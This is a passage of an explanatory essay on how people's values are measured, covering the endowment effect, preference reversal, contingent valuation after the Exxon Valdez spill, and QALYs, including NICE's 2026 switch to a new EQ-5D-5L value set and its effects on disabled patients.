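Her stated preference may be wrong as well, since people can say they want calm, serious posts and then ignore them. Milli and colleagues tested a ranking based on stated preferences by choosing the ten posts each user had rated highest out of the twenty or so collected. The resulting feed was less angry, but it also contained fewer posts from the user's political opponents. It reduced hostility towards the user's own side but not towards the other side. Users may well have wanted that, even if it was bad for political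 debate.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty posts in a row is unlike scrolling. The study also captured each feed at a single moment, so it can't show whether people would have been happier after a month with either one.

Twitter users could also switch the ranking off and see posts in chronological order. Someone who does this has made one deliberate choice against the ranked feed, perhaps after years of clicking on posts in it. An engineer who wants to show that user posts they value has to decide whether that choice should count for more than the clicks.

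## Do different ways of asking give the same values?

Twitter users clicked on one set of posts and said they wanted another, perhaps because clicking is so different from answering a survey. Two questions about the same thing can also produce different values, even when both are carefully worded and real money is at stake. Economists use the term *elicitation method* for a procedure that gets people to reveal how much they value something. If different methods give different values, anyone who says what a thing is worth to someone else has to explain their choice of method.

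### Buying and selling a mug

Ana would have paid £25 for her concert ticket and wouldn't have sold it for less than £45. Under standard economic theory, these two prices should be close. *What Explains Observed Reluctance to Trade?* (Zeiler, 2018) describes someone who is equally happy with one mug and $10 or with two mugs and $5. He should pay up to $5 for a second mug and, if he already has two, sell one for $5.

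The theory allows a gap when the stakes are large. A woman can't pay more for a life-saving operation than she can raise, but she might refuse any sum to go without it. Owning something also makes a person richer, and richer people usually put higher prices on things, but this effect is tiny for cheap goods. Suppose Ana has £30,000 and her price for a mug rises in proportion to her wealth. A free £5 mug makes her richer by one part in 6,000, so it should raise her price by less than a tenth of a penny.

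*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) tested this on 44 students at Cornell University. The researchers first ran markets in tokens that each student could exchange for a stated amount of cash. The students traded almost exactly as often as the theory predicted, so they understood the rules. The researchers then gave every second student a mug that cost $6 in the university bookshop and ran four markets in mugs, one of which would count for real.

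If owning a mug made no difference to how much students valued it, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands in each market, but the students traded between one and four. Practice didn't narrow the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. The median seller wanted $5.25 in all four markets, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first and $2.25 in the other three.

In two later experiments, the researchers added a group of "choosers", who didn't own a mug and chose at each price between a mug and that amount of cash.

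| Median value of a mug | No price tag | Price tag left on |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | $7.12 | $7.00 |
| Choosers | $3.12 | $3.50 |
| Buyers | $2.87 | $2.00 |

Sellers and choosers had the same options, since both would go home with either a mug or money. Yet sellers valued the mug at least twice as highly as choosers did. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the sellers were reluctant to part with something they owned, and called this reluctance the *endowment effect*. They explained it by *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

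### How large is the gap?

*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999; revised version published 2002) covers 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. For each experiment, Horowitz and McConnell divided the average selling price by the average buying price.

| Type of good | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Public goods and others without a market | 10.41 |
| Health and safety | 10.06 |
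| Ordinary private goods | 2.92 |
| Lotteries | 2.10 |
| Getting something sooner or later | 1.95 |
| All | 7.17 |

The median ratio was only 2.60, so a minority of very large ratios pulled up the average, even though the researchers had already excluded a ratio of 2,858 from a study of food contaminated with salmonella. The ratios were no lower when experimenters used real money, and they were higher among the general public than among students, so hypothetical questions and student participants don't explain the gap.

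Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, confirmed most of this with more studies. The overall ratio was 3.28, and environmental goods had the highest ratio, at 6.23. They used the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of extreme results, so their lower figures don't show that the gap had halved. They also found smaller gaps when people had experience of valuing the good. Horowitz and McConnell found larger gaps with *incentive-compatible* methods, which make honesty the best strategy, but Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller ones.

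One common incentive-compatible method draws the price at random after everyone has answered. Suppose a seller would accept $4 for her mug but asks for $6, hoping to drive up the price. If the draw is $5, she keeps a mug worth $4 to her instead of getting $5. Asking for more can never get her a better price, but people who are used to haggling may find that hard to believe.

In *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) argued that such misunderstandings might explain the whole gap. When they trained participants in the method and gave them paid practice with lotteries before asking them to value mugs, the gap for mugs disappeared.

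Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in a comment with the same title, pointed out that the lotteries in that study had shown a large gap under the same procedures. Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment effect theory, subject misconceptions and enhancement effect theory*, replied that the lotteries were the training, so people answered them untrained, and that some of the answers made no sense. They also noted that Isoni and colleagues' experiment had again found no gap for mugs. But *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap* (2015), a separate attempt to repeat the original experiment, did find one, and concluded that misunderstandings weren't its main cause.

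The gap is therefore common but not inevitable, and researchers still disagree about its cause. Zeiler, a party to the dispute, reviewed over 150 studies and concluded that no theory deserves to be called the leading one. Other reviewers still consider loss aversion the leading explanation. New explanations keep appearing. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026), for example, derives the gap mathematically from a difference between the conditions under which a buyer and a seller are indifferent to trading.

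### Preferring one bet and pricing the other higher

Selling and buying differ in what a person starts with. *Preference reversal* is harder to explain, because people can contradict themselves about two bets without owning either. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported it in 1971. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott used this pair of bets in a 1979 article:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Expected value |
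|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

The expected value is the average result per play over many plays. For the long shot, it is (11/36 × $16) − (25/36 × $1.50) = $3.85.

Many people who choose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they chose the safe bet. Grether and Plott suspected that careless answers or poor incentives caused this result, and set out to show that economists could ignore it. They found the inconsistency in 70% of safe-bet choices when they paid people according to their decisions, and in 56% when they didn't. Far fewer people who chose the long shot put a higher price on the safe bet, so random mistakes can't fully explain the pattern.

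One explanation is that people asked to name a price in dollars focus more on the dollars on offer. They start from the $16 prize and don't lower their price enough. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested several explanations and found that overpricing of the long shot accounted for most reversals.

People who reverse their preferences can lose money. Suppose a woman would buy or sell the long shot for $5 and the safe bet for $4, but would rather have the safe bet. A trader could sell her the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet from her for $4. She would be $1 poorer and have no bet. When Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu put people through trades like these in 1990, reversals soon became much rarer. This shows that people can learn to be consistent, but not whether their original choice or price was closer to what they wanted.

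### 2,000 birds or 200,000

Answers can also stay the same when they should probably change. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered waste-oil ponds.

| Birds saved | Average offer | Offer per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

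People can reasonably offer less than a hundred times as much to save 200,000 birds as to save 2,000, since the first few thousand may matter most and households have limited budgets. But it is hard to believe that people who had thought about the numbers would offer only 10% more for 200,000. Kahneman suggested that respondents were picturing a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that their offers expressed how strongly they felt about it. He and Knetsch also suggested that people are buying the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, which doesn't depend much on the number of birds.

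Defenders of such surveys blame this one's wording. The survey also told people what share of the bird population was at risk, which was under 1% for the two smaller numbers of birds and about 2% for the largest, so anyone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen all three problems as small. Richard Carson, an economist who designs valuation surveys, reviewed other studies in 1997 and found that in most of them people offered to pay more for larger benefits.

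Critics answer that the offers should increase by the right amount. If someone would pay $50 to clean up one lake and then, having paid, another $20 for a second, she should offer about $70 for both. In 2015, Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train applied this test to a survey about river and lake quality. People's offers for the parts added up to much more than their offer for the whole. This test is better than checking whether people offer more for more lakes, because it allows for people caring less about each additional lake.

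### The Exxon Valdez

These disputes became a legal matter after March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Fishermen could claim for lost income. But many Americans who would never visit the coast also minded the damage, and no market price measures what an unspoiled coast is worth to them.

The state of Alaska hired Carson and colleagues to estimate this loss by *contingent valuation*, a survey method that asks what people would pay for something in an imagined market or vote. They asked about a thousand people across the country whether they would vote for a programme of escort ships to prevent another such spill if it cost their household a stated one-off tax. From the answers, the team estimated that the median household would pay about $31, which they multiplied by roughly 90 million households to get $2.8 billion.

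Exxon funded research by critics of the method, including the bird survey. In 1991 the company settled the governments' civil claims for $900 million, so no court had to decide whether the $2.8 billion was a sound estimate. Congress had meanwhile ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills. The agency asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether it could rely on such surveys.

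The panel reported in 1993 that a good survey could be reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point, but it set demanding conditions. Researchers should interview a random sample, preferably in person, and ask for a yes or no vote on a specific programme at a specific cost. They should remind people of their budgets and of similar places the oil hadn't reached, let them decline to vote, and check that they had understood. The panel would also distrust any survey whose answers didn't vary enough with the scale of the damage.

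It also told researchers to ask about willingness to pay, because this gives lower figures. If the public already owned the coast, it would be more natural to ask how much people would accept for the damage. At the average ratio Horowitz and McConnell found between what people would accept and what they would pay for public goods, Alaska's $2.8 billion would have become about $29 billion. The real ratio could have been very different, but deciding who owned the coast might have changed the damages more than any improvement to the interviews.

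Economists still disagree about whether even the best surveys are good enough. In 2012 Jerry Hausman called the method "hopeless". He argued that people say they would pay more than they really would, that questions about buying and selling give different values, and that these values still don't change properly with the amount of the good being valued. Carson replied in the same journal issue that well-designed surveys avoid most of these problems, and that without surveys officials may in effect value a damaged coast at zero.

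Researchers have kept using the method. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, Richard Bishop and colleagues (2017) asked American households to vote on preventing another one. They estimated that households would pay at least $136 on average when the survey listed fewer injuries to nature and $153 when it listed more. The second figure implies a total of $17.2 billion. The difference shows that people noticed the longer list, but a critic can still ask why the additional injuries added only $17.

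### Error, construction or different questions?

The simplest explanation for these disagreements is that people have stable values and each method measures them with some error. If so, practice and clear instructions should make the methods give closer answers, as they did in Plott and Zeiler's experiment with mugs. People who offer more than others when buying would also ask for more than others when selling.

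In *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2019) tested the second prediction on 3,000 American adults. Each person gave real buying and selling prices for two lottery tickets, such as a 50% chance of winning about $10. People who gave a high selling price for one ticket usually gave a high one for the other, with a correlation of about 0.7, and buying prices were just as consistent. But the correlation between people's buying and selling prices for the same ticket was roughly zero.

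An invented example shows why this matters more than the average gap.

| Person | Buying price | Selling price if owning doubles it | Selling price if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £2 | £4 | £5 |
| Ben | £3 | £6 | £8 |
| Carla | £4 | £8 | £5 |
| Average | £3 | £6 | £6 |

If owning an item doubles everyone's price, an economist can halve the selling prices to get the buying prices. If the two prices are unrelated, halving the selling prices still gives the right average, but the economist would conclude that Ben would pay more than Carla, when he would pay less.

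Random error doesn't explain Chapman and colleagues' result, because each kind of price was consistent across tickets and fairly stable over six months. The correlation was a little higher in earlier experiments with students, between 0.15 and 0.2, and might be higher still for mugs. In a later version with 4,000 adults, Chapman and colleagues (2023) found little sign that people with larger gaps were more averse to losses in risky bets, which counts against the usual explanation of the endowment effect.

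Slovic and others think people often construct a value while answering a question, rather than having one ready. If so, irrelevant features of the question should affect the answer. In one of Slovic's experiments, people rated a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 as less attractive than the same bet with a possible loss of five cents added, though almost nobody would choose the added loss if they saw both bets side by side. The tiny loss apparently made the $9 look large. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a collection of survey answers from over 2,000 people, included three questions modelled on this kind of experiment. In all three, people who saw a version without a possible loss rated it lower, and a later wave of the survey produced similar results.

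Other evidence that people construct their values is less reliable. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students to consider a price based on the last digits of their social security number, and reported that students with higher digits then offered far more for goods such as a cordless keyboard. Later experimenters found much weaker effects. Chapman and colleagues' participants also gave similar prices six months apart, which we wouldn't expect if people constructed their values from nothing each time. People may instead construct values in habitual ways that depend on the kind of question.

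The methods may also disagree because their questions are about different things. A selling price is about giving something up, and someone who refuses any payment to accept a polluted lake may be objecting to what feels like a bribe. Horowitz and McConnell suggest that hunters asked about the price of a permit may have thought their answers would influence wildlife policy. The best evidence for this explanation would be that the answers converge once researchers remove such differences, or that people stand by both answers after seeing them together. The explanation fits preference reversal poorly, since few people would insist that the safe bet is both better and worth less.

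No single explanation fits every case. Error seems most plausible for cheap, familiar goods, where training can help. People seem most likely to construct a value when asked about things they have never had to price, such as 20,000 birds. Differences between the questions probably matter most when people are giving up something they think they have a right to keep.

Someone who claims to have measured another person's values therefore has to defend the choice of method as well as the arithmetic. If the methods disagree because of measurement error, the researcher should compare several and report a range. If people construct their values during the questioning, no value existed beforehand to be discovered, and the researcher has to show that the procedure gave people accurate information and enough time to think, much as the NOAA panel required. If the methods measure different things, the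 right one depends on the decision. Ana's £25 is the better guide for a friend deciding whether to buy her a ticket, but if the venue wants to take back a ticket she already has, it should offer her at least £45.

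## Who should put a number on illness and disability?

Ana can be asked about her ticket, and her answer affects only her and the venue. A health service has to compare benefits as different as migraine relief and two more months of life with cancer, on behalf of millions of people. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this when it assesses treatments for the National Health Service (NHS).

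NICE makes the comparison in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. Analysts multiply each year of life by a *health utility*, a number that rates a state of health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Five years at 0.6 make three QALYs, the same as three years in full health. They then divide a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings. In 2026 NICE raised the amount it will normally accept to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY.

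### Trading years and risking death

In a *time trade-off*, an interviewer asks someone to imagine living for ten years with an illness, such as constant moderate pain, and then dying. The interviewer then asks how many years in full health would be just as good. If she says seven, then 10 × *u* = 7 × 1, where *u* is the utility of life with that pain and 1 is the utility of full health, so *u* is 0.7.

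A *standard gamble* uses a risk of death instead of lost years. The interviewer offers the same woman a treatment that will either cure her pain or kill her at once. If the highest risk of death she would accept is 15%, then *u* = (0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × 0) = 0.85.

Standard gambles usually give higher numbers than time trade-offs for the same pain. Many people dread an immediate death so much that they refuse even a small risk of it, which makes the illness look mild. Time trade-offs can also distort the answer. Someone who cares little about what happens in ten years' time will readily give up distant years, which makes the illness look worse. A mother who wants to see her children grow up may refuse to give up any years, however much pain she is in.

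The choice of method can decide whether the NHS pays for a treatment. Suppose a cure for this pain costs £45,000 and lasts ten years. Under the time trade-off, it brings 10 × 0.3 = 3 QALYs at £15,000 each, compared with 1.5 QALYs at £30,000 each under the standard gamble.

People consider some states worse than death, and interviewers need a different question for those. In one version, people choose between ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state, and a smaller number of healthy years followed by death. If someone considers six healthy years as good as all twenty years, then 10 + 10*u* = 6, so *u*, the value of a year in the bad state, is −0.4.

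### From five questions to one number

Patients in drug trials rarely do any of this. They fill in a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version offers three answers to each question and a newer one offers five. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains that the answers form a five-digit profile, which on the newer version runs from 11111 for full health to 55555 for the worst state. Three answers per question give 243 possible profiles, and five give 3,125.

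A *value set* is the table or formula that turns a profile into a utility. To make one, researchers ask members of the public to value some of the profiles, usually by time trade-off, and estimate from their answers how much each problem lowers the utility. The economist Paul Dolan published the value set that NICE used until 2026. It works like this for two patients who both have some trouble with their usual activities:

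| | Moderate pain | Extreme pain |
|---|---|---|
| Full health | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Any problem at all | −0.081 | −0.081 |
| Some problems with usual activities | −0.036 | −0.036 |
| Pain | −0.123 | −0.386 |
| Extra deduction for any extreme problem | none | −0.269 |
| Health utility | 0.760 | 0.228 |

A drug that reduced extreme pain to moderate pain would therefore add 0.532 QALYs a year, about half of it from avoiding the extra deduction. That figure depends on the patient's report of how bad her pain is and on other people's judgments of how much such pain matters.

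Members of the public also disagree among themselves. *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider, 2024) used an online method to build a separate value set for each of 874 people. If half the public would value a health state at 0.3 and the other half at 0.9, the average would be 0.6, a value neither half would choose.

### Patients usually give higher numbers

In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, while nearly half did not. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because outsiders tend to assume that such lives are bad. People who were content often spoke of a balance between body, mind and spirit, and of good relationships. These ratings aren't health utilities, because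 a person can have a good life and still be willing to give up several years of it to be free of pain.

*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017), a review, concludes that people who have lived with a condition tend to give it a higher value than people who imagine it, especially when they are valuing their own health. Mental illness may be an exception. In a Swedish survey of about 46,000 people who valued their own health, anxiety and depression lowered the values more than any other problem on the questionnaire. Asking patients may therefore make most illnesses look milder and also change which ones look worst.

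One explanation is that healthy people focus too narrowly. Someone who reads "some problems in walking about" may think of stairs and buses, and forget the friends, books and meals that the illness doesn't affect. Patients may also understand the words differently from the public. Brazier and colleagues quote a patient with a spinal cord injury who, when asked about walking, "just kind of took it as wheeling". If he reports few problems on that basis, members of the public who value his answer will imagine someone who can walk.

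Another explanation is that patients adapt and healthy people don't expect them to. A footballer with bad knees may take up swimming, learn to use a stick, or come to care about other things. Healthy people asked about being blind for years may instead imagine the shock of going blind. In experiments reviewed by Brazier and colleagues, members of the public gave higher values to paraplegia after an exercise about adaptation, and higher values to rheumatoid arthritis after hearing recordings of patients describing how they had adapted.

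Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson compared these two explanations in *Disability and Sunshine* (2005). Asking people to think about the parts of life that a disability would leave unchanged did little to raise their estimates, while asking how they had coped with past misfortunes did more. This suggests that the failure to foresee adaptation matters more than narrow focus, although the first exercise may have had little effect because the prompt was weak.

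Patients may also use the scale differently from healthy people. A woman of 80 with arthritis may rate her health at 8 out of 10 because she compares herself with others at the clinic, though she would have called the same state a 5 when she was 40. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) tried to reduce this problem by giving kidney dialysis patients and healthy people handheld computers that asked about their mood many times during a week. They found no sign that the patients were less happy. People reporting their current mood have less reason to compare themselves with others, but they could still mean different things by the same number.

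The time trade-off avoids some of this because its unit is a year, which is the same length for everyone. However, someone who has been ill for decades has to imagine full health, and Brazier and colleagues think this may be as hard for her as imagining the illness is for a healthy person.

Studies of colostomies help separate these explanations. In a colostomy, a surgeon makes an opening in the abdomen so that waste passes into a bag. Surgeons can sometimes reverse it later. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith, Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues compared people living with a colostomy with people who used to have one. The two groups were about equally happy, but the former patients gave life with a colostomy a lower utility than current patients did.

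Former patients know what the bag is like, so ignorance can't fully explain why their numbers were lower. They may misremember how well they coped, or current patients may be making the best of something they can't change. The title favours the first explanation, but the comparison alone can't rule out the second.

*Happily Hopeless* (Smith et al., 2009) followed new colostomy patients for six months. Those with a permanent colostomy became more satisfied with their lives, while those who might have theirs reversed did not. Hoping for a reversal may have kept people from settling into their new lives. Yet almost anyone would choose a reversible colostomy over a permanent one. How satisfied people become with a condition is therefore poor evidence of how much they would give to avoid it. The same problem affects measures of welfare based on reported satisfaction.

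### Accuracy and the right to be asked

Most countries that use QALYs rely on the public's values, as NICE does, but Sweden's drug-benefits agency prefers the values of people who have the condition. In *Whom should we ask?*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) collected the arguments on both sides from 82 articles. They concluded that patients are probably the more accurate source, mainly because patients know more about what their condition is like, but they didn't consider the question settled.

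They also found that many arguments for asking the public have nothing to do with accuracy. For example, people often say that taxpayers should decide because they pay. That may be a good reason to let the public set the health budget, but it doesn't mean taxpayers know what it is like to use a wheelchair.

Some arguments for asking the public instead of patients concern accuracy. Patients might exaggerate their suffering to win funding for a cure, whereas people who don't know which illness they will get have no such motive. But patients tend to rate their health higher than the public does, which makes a cure look less valuable, so Helgesson and colleagues think this worry is mostly unfounded.

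A better argument is that patients may stop noticing what they have lost. A man who can no longer travel may have given up wanting to, and may honestly report that he misses nothing. He can't be wrong about the value of his health state if it depends only on how the state feels to him, but if lost opportunities also count, a healthy observer may see a loss that he doesn't. Patients may give a higher number because they have learned to use a wheelchair well, which seems a good reason, or because they have lowered their expectations, which seems a worse one. A single utility can't distinguish the two. Philosophers discuss such lowered expectations as the problem of adaptive preferences.

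Patients' values are also very hard to collect. In three online surveys with 8,600 respondents, Brazier and his co-authors found people in only 586 of the 3,125 health states that the newer questionnaire can describe, and only six states had more than 200 people. They estimate that finding 200 people in one of the rarer states could mean screening a million. In the Swedish survey, about one person in a thousand had the most severe mobility problems. The sickest people are also the least able to complete a long interview. It may also be cruel to ask a dying patient how many years she would give up for a cure that doesn't exist.

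Brazier and colleagues therefore favour informing the public before asking them to value health states. They cite a review that includes 14 studies of this approach, which used videos, recordings, simulated symptoms or time to reflect. Several brought the public's values closer to patients', though it is hard to prove that people had become better informed rather than just more sympathetic. Nobody has shown that the approach would work for thousands of health states.

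For a tax-funded service, the most promising approach is still to have patients report what life with a condition is like, and then let the public decide how much of it they would accept in exchange for a longer life. It is promising for much the same reason that Fatima decided best once her doctor had told her the risks. Sweden's approach gives less weight to taxpayers, and England's gives almost none to patients, who know what the condition is like.

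### The disability-rights objection

Many disabled people object to putting any number on illness and disability. The philosopher John Harris argued in 1987 that QALYs expose people to "double jeopardy". A woman who becomes paralysed has already been unlucky. If she later needs life-saving treatment, each year it gives her counts for less because she is paralysed, so she may be less likely to get it.

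An obvious remedy is to use higher numbers for disability, such as those disabled people themselves give. But this creates a problem that health economists call the *QALY trap*. Compare saving a paralysed woman's life for ten years with curing her paralysis for ten years, if her life isn't in danger:

| Utility of paralysis | QALYs from saving her life | QALYs from curing her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
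| 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

Each row adds up to ten, because 10*u* + 10(1 − *u*) = 10 whatever the utility is. Raising the utility makes her survival count for more and her cure count for less. If paralysis had a utility of 1, a health service would save her as readily as anyone else but would see no benefit in treating the paralysis.

Peter Singer and colleagues replied to Harris in 1995 that self-interested people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would want the system that produced the most QALYs, since it would give them the best prospects overall. But people may not reason this way. In surveys in the 1990s, the economist Erik Nord found that many people didn't want to give lower priority to patients who would be in poorer health than others after treatment. They apparently cared about fairness between patients as well as the total amount of health.

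Defenders of QALYs can also point out that a body like NICE judges treatments for whole groups of patients, without checking whether a particular man with pneumonia also uses a wheelchair. This is a good reply to Harris's example, but it doesn't work when the disease being treated is also the cause of the disability. If a drug gives people with a disabling muscle disease five more years at a utility of 0.4, those years count as two QALYs, while five more years for people who are otherwise well would count as nearly five.

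The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American research group, supplements the QALY with a measure that counts every added year of life equally, whoever gets it. This removes the discount for disability, but it also counts two extra years in agony the same as two extra years in comfort, a difference patients might well care about.

The objection has had more influence on American law than on English practice. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration care for poor patients, partly because the state had relied on public ratings of life with various conditions, which officials thought could reflect prejudice against disabled people. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers or pays. The Act also bars it from using similar measures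 that discount the value of a life because of disability.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, but it bars officials from using research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that bars organisations receiving its funding, including state health programmes and most hospitals, from denying or limiting care by using a measure that discounts longer life on the basis of disability.

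These limits restrict how public programmes and funded organisations use QALYs and similar measures, but leave private researchers free to calculate them. The 2022 and 2024 provisions focus on the value of longer life, so a measure could satisfy both and still undervalue treatments that improve a disabled person's life without extending it.

### England replaces its value set

For more than two decades, NICE valued illness using the preferences of people interviewed in 1993. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) produced a new set of values for the newer questionnaire, which has five possible answers to each question. The public rated only 5.1% of health states as worse than death in the new set, compared with over a third in the old set. NICE declined to use the new set after independent reviewers raised concerns about the interviews and the statistics, so analysts had to convert answers to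 the new questionnaire into values from the old set.

The replacement comes from *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, by Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and six colleagues (2026). They carried out 1,200 time trade-off interviews with a representative sample of adults, nearly all by video, and left out any valuation that a participant wanted to reconsider. The interviews covered 102 health states, and a statistical model estimated values for the other 3,023. NICE consulted on the change in the spring and confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the drug industry's trade body.

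The worst possible state has almost the same value in both sets, −0.594 in the old and −0.567 in the new, but the states in between have higher values in the new one. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reports that the average across all states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. The old set's values were low partly because it made an extra deduction for any state with an extreme problem, which applied to 211 of its 243 states.

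When analysts convert old values to new ones, the utilities of severe health states generally rise more than those of mild ones. This places illness further from death and closer to full health on the scale. For example, if an illness had a utility of 0.4 untreated and 0.7 treated, and these became 0.6 and 0.8, the gain from treatment would fall from 0.3 to 0.2.

| Treatment | Old values | New values |
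|---|---|---|
| Ten years of better health for £60,000 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 QALYs, or £20,000 each | 10 × 0.2 = 2 QALYs, or £30,000 each |
| Two extra years in the ill state for £24,000 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 QALYs, or £30,000 each | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 QALYs, or £20,000 each |

The treatments work exactly as they did before and cost the same, but the better buy has become the worse one.

Biz and colleagues found this pattern in real decisions. They took 39 decisions NICE published between 2016 and 2024, converted the utilities to the new scale, and reran the original economic models.

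| Type of drug | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | 12.5% higher | 11.1% lower |
| Not for cancer, lengthens life | 11 | Higher in 7, lower in 4 | Lower in 7, higher in 4 |
| Not for cancer, doesn't lengthen life | 11 | 37.5% lower | 61.4% higher |

Every cancer drug did better, and every drug that didn't lengthen life did worse. The drugs that did worse were for conditions such as migraine, psoriasis, ulcerative colitis and sleep apnoea. Biz and colleagues chose the decisions to cover different kinds of treatment, so the averages may not hold for all of NICE's work. The directions of the changes are more certain, because they follow from how the scale has changed.

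### NICE's reasons

NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) argues that the population, its health care and its attitudes to illness have changed since the early 1990s. Interview and statistical methods have improved too, and an independent team checked the new study throughout. NICE also no longer has to convert answers from one questionnaire into values designed for another.

Nobody can say how much of the 37.5% fall comes from the public caring less about quality of life. NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* explains that people are less willing than in the old study to give up years of life to avoid poor health, but it adds that the questionnaire and the methods changed as well. If the 1993 interviewers had used today's methods, they might have got values closer to the new ones.

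The same answers can produce different scores depending on the value set. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, took questionnaires that 7,169 adults had completed in 2017 and scored them in several ways. The average utility was 0.891 with the new value set and 0.833 when converted to the old one. The researchers warn that this doesn't show which is more accurate, because there is no independent standard to check either against.

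They also compared the new value set with the one NICE had rejected. The overall averages were almost identical, at 0.891 and 0.885. But among people who said their health was very bad, who have the most at stake, the averages were 0.243 and 0.313. The sets differed this much even though both came from recent interviews with the public and used the same questionnaire.

NICE therefore has a strong case that the new values better record what the public says when researchers ask carefully. NICE also claims in its review that they let it estimate health benefits "more accurately", but the case for this is weaker because it also depends on whether healthy people can judge how bad an illness is.

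Participants in the new study also answered questions about their own imagined health, not about what the NHS should pay for. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, points out that these questions can have different answers. A woman might give up very little of her own life to avoid pain, but still think the NHS should relieve a dying stranger's pain before it pays to prolong his life. In studies of priorities at the end of life, many people favour comfort over extra time, while the new value set tends to favour extra time.

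The new set gives relatively more weight to anxiety and depression and to usual activities, and less to mobility and self-care. OHE suggests that this may benefit treatments for mental illness. A depression drug could still fare worse overall if the narrower range of values outweighs the change in weights.

### Who might lose

In its *Equality and health inequality impact assessment (EHIA)* (2026), NICE says that the change is likely to have a "disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people and acknowledges that it could be indirectly discriminatory. NICE lists multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and Parkinson's disease among the conditions whose treatments might look less cost-effective. Other disabled people are likely to gain, including people with cancer, which counts as a disability in English law.

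In response, NICE plans to brief its committees about the groups at risk and remind them of the flexibility they already have. Committees can accept a higher cost per QALY for treatments that reduce health inequalities, which could help. They can also accept evidence from another questionnaire where the EQ-5D works badly for a condition, but that is less useful here because a treatment for psoriasis can lose QALYs even if the EQ-5D describes the patients perfectly.

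Using patients' values might not have helped these groups either. If people with psoriasis rate their lives higher than the public expects, a drug that clears their skin will show a smaller benefit. This is the QALY trap again, in which higher ratings help patients whose lives a drug prolongs but hurt those whose lives it only improves.

NICE already gives extra weight to treatments for severe conditions by multiplying their QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7. Under the new values, this weight changed in only two of 57 decisions analysed, falling from 1.7 to 1.2 in both. So the weighting won't make things much worse for people with disabling conditions, but it won't compensate them either.

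NICE doesn't expect many patients to lose access to treatments. It argues that most of the affected drugs brought only small QALY gains, so a small price cut could make up for the change. For example, a drug that adds 0.02 QALYs for an extra £500 costs £25,000 per QALY. If the gain falls by 37.5%, the cost per QALY rises to £40,000, and the company must cut the price by £187.50 to return to £25,000. That cut is under 4% of the price if the drug costs £5,000 and replaces one that costs £4,500, but more than a third if the drug costs £500 and replaces nothing. NICE says its confidential price data support its view, but outsiders can't check them.

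The industry is less confident. Its trade body examined 71 past appraisals, and Lamb reports that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions. The body's members have an obvious interest in higher prices, though many also sell cancer drugs, which should benefit.

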